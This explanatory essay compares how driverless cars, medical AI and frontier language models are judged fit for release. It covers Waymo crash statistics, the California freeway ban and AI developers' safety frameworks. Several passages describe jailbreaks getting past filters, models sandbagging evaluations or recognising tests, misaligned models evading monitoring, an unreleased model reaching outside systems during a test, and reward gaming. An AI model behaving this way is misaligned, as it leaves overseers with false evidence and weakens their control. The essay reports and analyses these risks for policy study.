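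The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) updated two guidance documents on health software in January 2026. In *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff advises makers of wellness products who want to avoid the rules for medical devices to keep their claims, design and marketing away from diagnosis. Software that advises clinicians can also avoid those rules, but only if clinicians can understand and independently review its recommendations, according to *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. A company that sold GPT-4o to the public to diagnose chest pain would find it much harder to avoid the rules, even though the model would be the same.

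OpenAI reports that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, but as Chen and colleagues point out, general-purpose models do not have to pass the review that medical products face before sale. In its 2025 guidelines, OpenAI told its models to give medical information but not definitive advice, and to refer users to professionals. Chen and colleagues regard such rules as a company's own substitute for regulation.

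Judging a model by its intended use fits the evidence that results depend on who uses it and how. The weakness of this approach is that people use general chatbots to interpret symptoms whether or not the maker offers them for that purpose. Participants in the Oxford trial used ordinary models this way, and no regulator requires a developer to run such a trial before release.

The FDA is considering how to regulate medical devices built on generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on assessing the devices' risks, evaluating them before sale and monitoring them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The proposals do not cover every chatbot that answers a health question. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a framework that places devices on two axes, how independently they act and how serious the consequences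 of a wrong output would be. A model's benchmark score would not change a device's position on either axis, because both depend on what the device does in a particular use.

In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) reports that the FDA has received hundreds of comments from patients, health providers and companies. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question whether the agency has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

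## Driverless cars: a safety record measured on the road

The Oxford researchers had to recruit volunteers to learn how chatbots perform with real users. For driverless cars, much of that evidence comes from ordinary operation, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes over that distance than average human drivers would have had on the same streets. This figure measures safety, the part of readiness that engineering gain leaves out, but it doesn't measure usefulness.

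### How Waymo builds its crash rate

Waymo divides the number of its cars involved in crashes by the miles they drove without a human driver. It takes the crashes from its reports to NHTSA and groups them by severity: any injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and it counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars.

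The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways because its own freeway mileage is still small. It weights the benchmark toward the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes nationally are not reported to police. Without this increase, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74 percent lower than the human rate instead of 82 percent lower.

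The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's crashes usually involve someone else's car, so the rate per driver is the fair comparison. Using the total number of crashes would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad relative to people, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

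| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes (approx.) | Crashes expected of human drivers (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 | 58 |

Chance alone is very unlikely to explain these differences. The 95 percent range for the reduction in injury crashes, based on 183 crashes, is about 79 to 85 percent. The range for serious crashes is wider, about 85 to 99 percent, because there were only three.

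Errors in the human benchmark could matter more than chance. Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco and a 65 percent reduction in Los Angeles. Its own injury crash rate is only about a quarter higher in Los Angeles than in San Francisco, but the human benchmark is 2.7 times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles. Most of the difference between the two reductions therefore comes from the estimated crash rates for human drivers.

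### Outside checks and objections

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, made its own comparison and found an overall rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 through 2024 and all crashes serious enough to report to the police.

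Both analyses find a lower overall crash rate for Waymo, but they differ on individual cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco, where Waymo's own analysis shows the largest reduction. In Austin, the institute found a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. The analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, so they need not match, but the figures for individual cities are less reliable than the overall result.

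Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was skeptical of the institute's comparison because driverless crash data is much harder to sort through than human crash data. Waymo says no perfect comparison exists. Its benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re accounted for old cars in a study of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. No similar comparison exists for drunk driving, because nobody records how many miles sober people drive. Waymo's figure shows the effect of replacing the average driver, which is useful for public policy, but a careful driver deciding whether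 to take a robotaxi would need a stricter comparison.

Crash statistics also miss harm that occurs without a collision. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, a 2026 news article, describes a report that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such delays rarely appear in the data companies send to NHTSA. Crash rates also leave out cars that pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA is investigating whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

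The rate describes the whole service, which includes both the driving software and the remote employees a car can ask for more information in an unusual situation. A readiness measure should include these employees, just as engineering gain includes the pumps, but the same software might have a different record with fewer or slower employees.

### Why disengagements misled

People often compared companies by disengagements per mile before the companies had many driverless miles. A disengagement happens when a safety driver takes over from the automated system or the system hands back control. California required companies to report disengagements every year, and a low rate looked like progress toward removing the driver.

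A safety driver may take over to prevent a crash or just to avoid annoying the driver behind, and a raw count of disengagements includes both. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, describes how developers can work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed without the intervention. The count also depends on the route, so a company that tests on quiet suburban roads can report a better figure than a more capable rival that tests downtown.

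Companies could also improve the figure without improving the car. If a company told its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, disengagements would fall but testing would become more dangerous. The measure therefore fails two of the five conditions, because reporting it can change the behavior it measures and a better figure can accompany lower safety. A company would find it much harder to manipulate its count of injury crashes, because other people are usually there to report them.

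The measure is also meaningless for cars without a safety driver. The California State Assembly counted more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them driverless.

### The miles needed to prove safety

Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a fleet has a death rate of F per mile, the probability that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n, which for such a small F is almost exactly e^(−F × n). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than F, this probability must be 5 percent or less, so

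n = −ln(0.05) / F

The numerator is about 3. Dividing it by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

If one person dies during testing, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. To measure a death rate of this size to within 20 percent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. A safer car would need more miles, because its failures would be rarer.

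Injuries are easier to measure because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula requires only about 4 million miles without an injury, so Waymo can publish a convincing figure for injuries but not for deaths. Its total of 271 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's minimum, but Waymo says this is too few to compare death rates. It instead counts deaths together with serious injuries. The formula also assumes that the same car drives all the miles, while Waymo's total combines many versions of its software and hardware.

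A company cannot cover such distances with a small test fleet. It has to deploy the cars first, so most of the evidence about deaths comes too late to inform the decision to deploy.

Some engineers think this calculation makes the problem look harder than it is. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nothing were known about it except its miles. The post proposes asking instead how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers had before the car reached the road. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes several estimates in the billions of miles for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275-million-mile figure does not depend on a bell curve, so this criticism does not apply to it. The mailing-list objection is stronger, but it requires evidence from before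 deployment that is good enough to justify the engineers' confidence.

### Release in stages

Regulators and companies deal with this problem by expanding gradually. California requires a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to carry the public. Rules the state approved in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for ordinary cars (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

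The required 50,000 miles of driving can expose very poor systems and gives engineers time to find faults, but the distance is too short to distinguish a safe car from a moderately unsafe one. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have an 83 percent chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A fleet with twice that crash rate would still have a 69 percent chance.

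The permit also limits where the car may drive. Engineers call the places, roads and conditions for which a system is approved its operational design domain, or operating domain. Until November 2025, Waymo's domain in California covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, in the south, mainly the city of Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then enlarged it. To collect fares, Waymo also needs approval from a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, which did not approve a January 2026 filing until August. Regulators can later narrow these permits, as they can a fusion plant's license.

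A small domain limits the harm from an unexpected fault and produces evidence for the next expansion. That evidence is weaker the more the next domain differs from the last. For example, a million miles driven in one city's center is good evidence of safety in a similar center, but not in snow.

Simulation can fill some of the gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is the closest thing driving has to a capability benchmark, but all the tasks come from human mistakes. A driverless car may also make mistakes that people rarely make, and old crash records contain few of those.

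Before each release, Waymo compares the new version's performance with acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, driving behavior and operation. It then presents the evidence in a safety case, a written argument that the evidence shows no "unreasonable risk". Waymo says it uses this process to decide whether a version is safe enough to release, and uses the crash record only to check that decision afterwards. Developers of language models have begun to use safety cases too.

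The approach is sensible, since no version could drive hundreds of millions of miles before its release. But Waymo chooses the criteria and has a commercial interest in meeting them. Its safety case is supposed to include an independent analysis of the process, which helps only if the analysts can challenge the criteria as well as the results.

Delaying release can also cause harm. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument holds only if the cars are at least slightly safer than human drivers where they are released. Waymo now has good evidence of this for city streets, but it had much less for freeways.

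### The freeway ban

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). It paused them the following May because cars had entered construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the recall report described more than a dozen construction-zone incidents, and Waymo resumed the rides later in the year.

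The problem returned, and on 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

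On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

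On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, which Rivers reports cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and has no permanent fix yet, so Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways. The other concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal, but something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had already completed the software update for this second recall on 6 November.

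Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries and arose in unusual circumstances. It calls them "largely isolated incidents" and says it is working with state officials to resume freeway rides. In earlier disputes, the company cited its 82 percent reduction in injury crashes and 95 percent reduction in serious ones.

The absence of injuries counts only slightly in Waymo's favor. Kalra and Paddock's reasoning also applies to a short series of incidents. If each of the 11 incursions had carried a 24 percent chance of injuring someone, there would still have been a 5 percent chance that all 11 ended harmlessly. The incidents therefore rule out only a very high risk of injury, and the people exposed to that risk include road workers without a car to protect them. The DMV's phrase "recurrent incursions" is more accurate than "isolated", because the fault returned after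 a pause, a recall and a return to service.

Waymo's crash record could not have shown how well its cars handle closures, because it excludes freeways and, even on city streets, would not count a car that entered a closed area but hit nobody. The relevant figure would be the share of closures that the cars handled correctly, which can't be calculated from the 11 failures without knowing how many closures the cars encountered.

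Even an average that included freeways could have hidden the problem. Suppose Waymo drove 2 percent of its miles in a setting where its cars had injury crashes at five times the human benchmark. Its overall rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.03 injury crashes per million miles, still 73 percent below the benchmark. Waymo could truthfully advertise a large safety gain even though its cars were far more dangerous than human drivers in that setting.

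California restricted Waymo only on freeways, where the evidence was bad, and its rides on city streets continue. Before the DMV lifts the restriction, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has set no date for doing so. For now, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which is the first of California's stages.

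## Releasing the most capable models: when capability raises the safety requirement

California restricted Waymo because its cars handled closed lanes badly, and more capable cars would have had less trouble. But a language model that knows more biology or finds software flaws faster can do more damage if misused, so safeguards that were adequate for its predecessor may be too weak. Raising a fusion plant's scientific gain never lowers its engineering gain, other things being equal, but making an AI model more capable can make it less fit for release.

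A simple formula shows how large the effect can be:

extra attacks per year = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × added chance of success

Suppose, for illustration, that people try 1,000 times a year to get a model's help with a biological weapon. The filters let 1 percent of attempts through, and the model's help adds 1 in 10,000 to an attacker's chance of success. That gives an average of one extra successful attack every thousand years. If a new model adds 1 in 100 and the filters stay the same, the average rises to one every ten years. To restore the old level of risk, the filters could let through only 1 attempt in 10,000. This calculation also overstates how well the filters work, because anyone who finds a way around them (a "jailbreak") can share it, and many more attempts then get through.

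Greater capability can also strengthen safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the same AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against misuse, and that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices. So the reversal is a danger only when safeguards improve more slowly than the model.

### How the thresholds work

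Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework in which the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in advance, tests its models for those abilities, and strengthens its safeguards when a model reaches a threshold.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The third threshold covers AI systems that have enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage, and the fourth covers the automation of research,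 above all AI research.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Such a model could do harm through OpenAI's own use of it, or if someone stole it.

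Google DeepMind builds its framework around "critical capability levels", which Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines by what a model could do without additional safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests followed by a broader assessment, which ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
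| Threshold | Four capability thresholds | High and Critical levels | Critical capability levels |
| What crossing it calls for | Stronger safeguards, and a strong argument that catastrophic harm is unlikely | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: safeguards during development as well | A written safety case before broad deployment |
| Who decides | The company; a separate trust can request outside review | Company leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |

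All three companies make the final decision themselves, though Anthropic allows the most outside scrutiny. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve the safety case before a model is released broadly, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* credits the April 2026 update with several improvements but calls its governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgment.

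Anthropic has also loosened its policy so that crossing a threshold no longer leads automatically to a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the first version, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It makes the serious argument that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

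### One ability from test to release

The lower biological threshold shows how a release decision works in practice. The developer first has to turn the threshold's description into tests. For instance, it can ask the model difficult laboratory questions, or have experts compare plans that novices wrote with and without the model's help. The policy does not fix the tests in advance because Anthropic thinks it cannot yet specify which ones will be decisive.

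A capable model can score low if the test is weak. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its record of changes to the policy that some of its early evaluations omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It judged the resulting risk to be low. To get a trustworthy negative result, a developer has to try as hard to draw out the ability as a determined attacker would.

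The next step is to compare the result with the threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the threshold, or if they had passed it but the company had added the required safeguards and confirmed that the model did not need still stronger ones. Many models fall between these two cases because their scores neither rule out the ability nor establish it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added the stronger safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model had passed the threshold.

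Those safeguards come in layers. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic described access controls that depend on who the user is, classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of finished conversations, and a procedure for repairing the filters when someone finds a jailbreak. The current policy adds rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses and security measures against theft of the model. Vetted researchers can receive exemptions from the filters so that a vaccine laboratory, for example, can still use the model.

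The developer then has to test the safeguards separately from the model. Specialists try to get dangerous help from the model despite its filters, and the developer records how often they succeed and how much effort they need. OpenAI writes separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, both inform the decision to deploy. The Safety Advisory Group reads the evidence and recommends a level of protection.

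No framework specifies how good the safeguards must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, approves of the kinds of safeguards OpenAI lists against misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The objection is fair, because "sufficiently minimized" is a judgment, and two honest committees could reach different conclusions from the same reports.

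OpenAI followed this procedure in June 2025, when its models approached the High level for biology, and has since applied the same principle to cyberattacks. The framework has worked less well for cyber capability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting the framework, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test.

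### Safety cases

A safety case uses these pieces of evidence to support each step of an argument for a claim. In the biological example, the claim might be that releasing a certain model to the public will not significantly raise the chance of a catastrophic attack. A developer can argue for this in two ways.

The first argument, from inability, is that the model cannot give novices significant help even if it cooperates fully, and the evidence is its low test score. Here a capability measure serves as the safety evidence, so capability and safety can't be fully separate measurements. This argument doesn't depend on filters, honest users or preventing theft of the model, so it is the more robust of the two as long as the model remains unable to help.

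The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability fails as soon as a new model has that ability. The developer must then argue that safeguards will keep users from exploiting it, using evidence from monitoring records, security tests and attacks on the filters. Evidence that earlier models lacked the ability doesn't show that the safeguards work, so a developer that had relied on inability for years might have very little of the evidence it suddenly needed.

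Anthropic's policy describes this shift for its sabotage threshold. The company expects its safety case to be fairly simple at first and to rely heavily on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects to add limits on access, review of the model's code, monitoring, and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive people.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a safety case of this mixed kind. It argues through eight numbered claims that misaligned models (those with aims their developers did not intend) are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through their work inside the company. The first is a claim of inability, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern the models' inclinations. In two more, the report argues that monitoring and other barriers would probably limit the damage if the earlier claims were wrong.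 Another claim is that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong.

The wording shows where the case is weakest. Anthropic considers severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely", but thinks that if it did exist, catastrophic harm would be only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A single score would hide that difference. The report also lists limitations, including that the models may have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, that abilities may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company thinks.

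That last limitation is especially dangerous for arguments from inability. No fusion laboratory benefits from a low scientific gain, but a developer whose model scores low on a dangerous ability can avoid expensive safeguards and release sooner. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's policy recommends that once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, developers examine whether those systems could have manipulated the key evidence.

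### Before a model goes on sale in the European Union

The European Union has made part of this procedure a legal expectation. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the act's obligations also apply to companies that do not sign. The Code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

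A company that follows the Code must have a written safety framework before it places such a model on the market, with risk levels defined mainly by capability. It must assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Qualified outside evaluators must take part unless the company can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe, or has looked for evaluators and found none.

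The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a margin for error in its tests and for safeguards that turn out weaker than expected. If they are not, it must not go ahead. It must explain its reasoning, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold, in a model report for the EU's AI Office. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and complete the report within 15 working days.

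This is close to a compulsory safety case, but it differs from the license that a fusion plant needs because the AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release. The Office can investigate, demand changes and impose fines afterwards. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with the Code and with California's law on the most advanced models.

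### A threshold met by forecast

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI research. It based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models.

The policy permits this. A company can meet the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition applies when Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without AI's help, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective resources behind a model ninefold, a year at the doubled rate would multiply them 81-fold. Doubling the researchers' productivity would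 not be enough, since twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

One day before the filing, the company said in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest model, that the model was below the threshold but that this assessment was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the filing and the documentation can both be true, because the documentation concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. Testing one model cannot measure how fast that research is progressing.

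METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's previous policy had a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but warned that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

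Acting on a forecast helps because a company that waits for proof of acceleration may have too little time left to prepare. But it also makes the threshold less like a measurement, because people outside the company can repeat a test but can't check a forecast without the company's internal data. METR's staff had access to that data, but most people do not.

### Anthropic pauses general release

Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to let safety and security keep up with development, and to last until the company's filters against misuse improve.

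Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the next model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He considers six weeks substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

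The pretraining delay postpones the creation of a more capable model, as OpenAI's Critical level can. The release pause holds back the general use of existing models without changing their capability, as the High level does. The pause is the clearest case so far of a company treating readiness as separate from capability, because release depends on better filters and higher benchmark scores would not bring it forward.

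Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful development can make AI safe. The pause does not supply that argument, but Anthropic gave something up by pausing, which is at least evidence that it believes its filters matter.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The limits would need a common measure. Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki, 2026).

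Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Take the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, call it q, and average −log q over the whole text:

loss = average of −log q

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, though researchers usually quote the loss instead.

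OpenAI measures loss on its internal code, which it keeps out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. The typical probability given to the right token rose only from 37 to 47 percent between the two, which shows that a small change in loss can represent a large gain in ability.

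Pachocki's proposal has advantages. A developer can measure loss before training the model to act as an assistant, so a limit on loss could stop a project early. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that loss has also remained informative while many benchmarks have become too easy. Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural measure to track and set limits around. Pachocki also proposed that companies combine it with other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone.

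Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. Loss covers only pretraining. Much of a model's skill at science and programming now comes from a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good results. By Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. Lorica gives a score of 149 for o3, also with roughly the same loss.

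In the first section's terms, loss has a tight boundary. It also has no known conversion to the wider measure, since models with roughly the same loss scored up to 22 points apart. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly. It also quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

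Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress in capability would continue under a limit on how low a model's perplexity could go. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of those models, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true for the leading companies, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it would be, particularly once the limit gave companies a reason to put all their effort into the later stages.

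Kaplan worries about that incentive. A company that reaches the limit on loss could turn to more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A model trained with rewards can learn to score well without doing what its developers intended. The limit could therefore slow capability gains while also reducing safety.

A company could also lower or raise its reported loss without changing the model's knowledge, because loss per token depends on how the company divides text into tokens. Suppose a passage of 250 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, or 225 in total. If the company divides the same passage into 300 tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the total stays at 225 but the loss per token falls to 0.75. That drop of 0.15 is about the difference between GPT-4o and the models that began to resolve open mathematical problems. Under a cap, a company would use longer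 tokens to raise the loss per token and make its model look weaker. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would prevent this, but not other ways of changing the result, such as testing on harder text.

Each company currently measures loss on its own code in its own units. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that readers can therefore compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. A common limit would need a shared test text that no company had trained on, and someone to keep it secret.

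Perplexity isn't even a reliable guide to accuracy, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. For example, two models might answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 99 percent on nine questions and 0.1 percent on the tenth. The second gives it 70 percent on seven and 40 percent on three. The first is right nine times and the second seven, but the second has the lower (better) perplexity, 1.7 against 2.0, because the first model's one confident mistake raises its perplexity so much. This matters less for long-run trends than for close comparisons between two models, which a legal limit would require.

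### Threshold, score or argument

Some people would regulate release by capability thresholds alone, which works well for models below the threshold. Their best argument is that the absence of a dangerous ability protects better than any safeguard, because filters can fail and thieves can remove them, but nobody can extract help that a model is unable to give. A company can also write a threshold down before it has a finished product to sell, when it is easier to be strict. But most of the difficult decisions now concern models above the threshold, where a higher capability score can't show whether the filters work.

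A separate readiness score would address that gap. If Anthropic is to resume general release when its filters have improved, someone has to decide how much improvement is enough, and a threshold set in advance would be harder to relax under commercial pressure. The score could measure how many hours skilled attackers need to find a jailbreak that works across many dangerous requests, or how long the company takes to fix one. Lorica similarly asks for at least as much attention to progress in monitoring AI systems as to the usual measures of their performance. Pachocki's monitoring milestone would also need such a measure.

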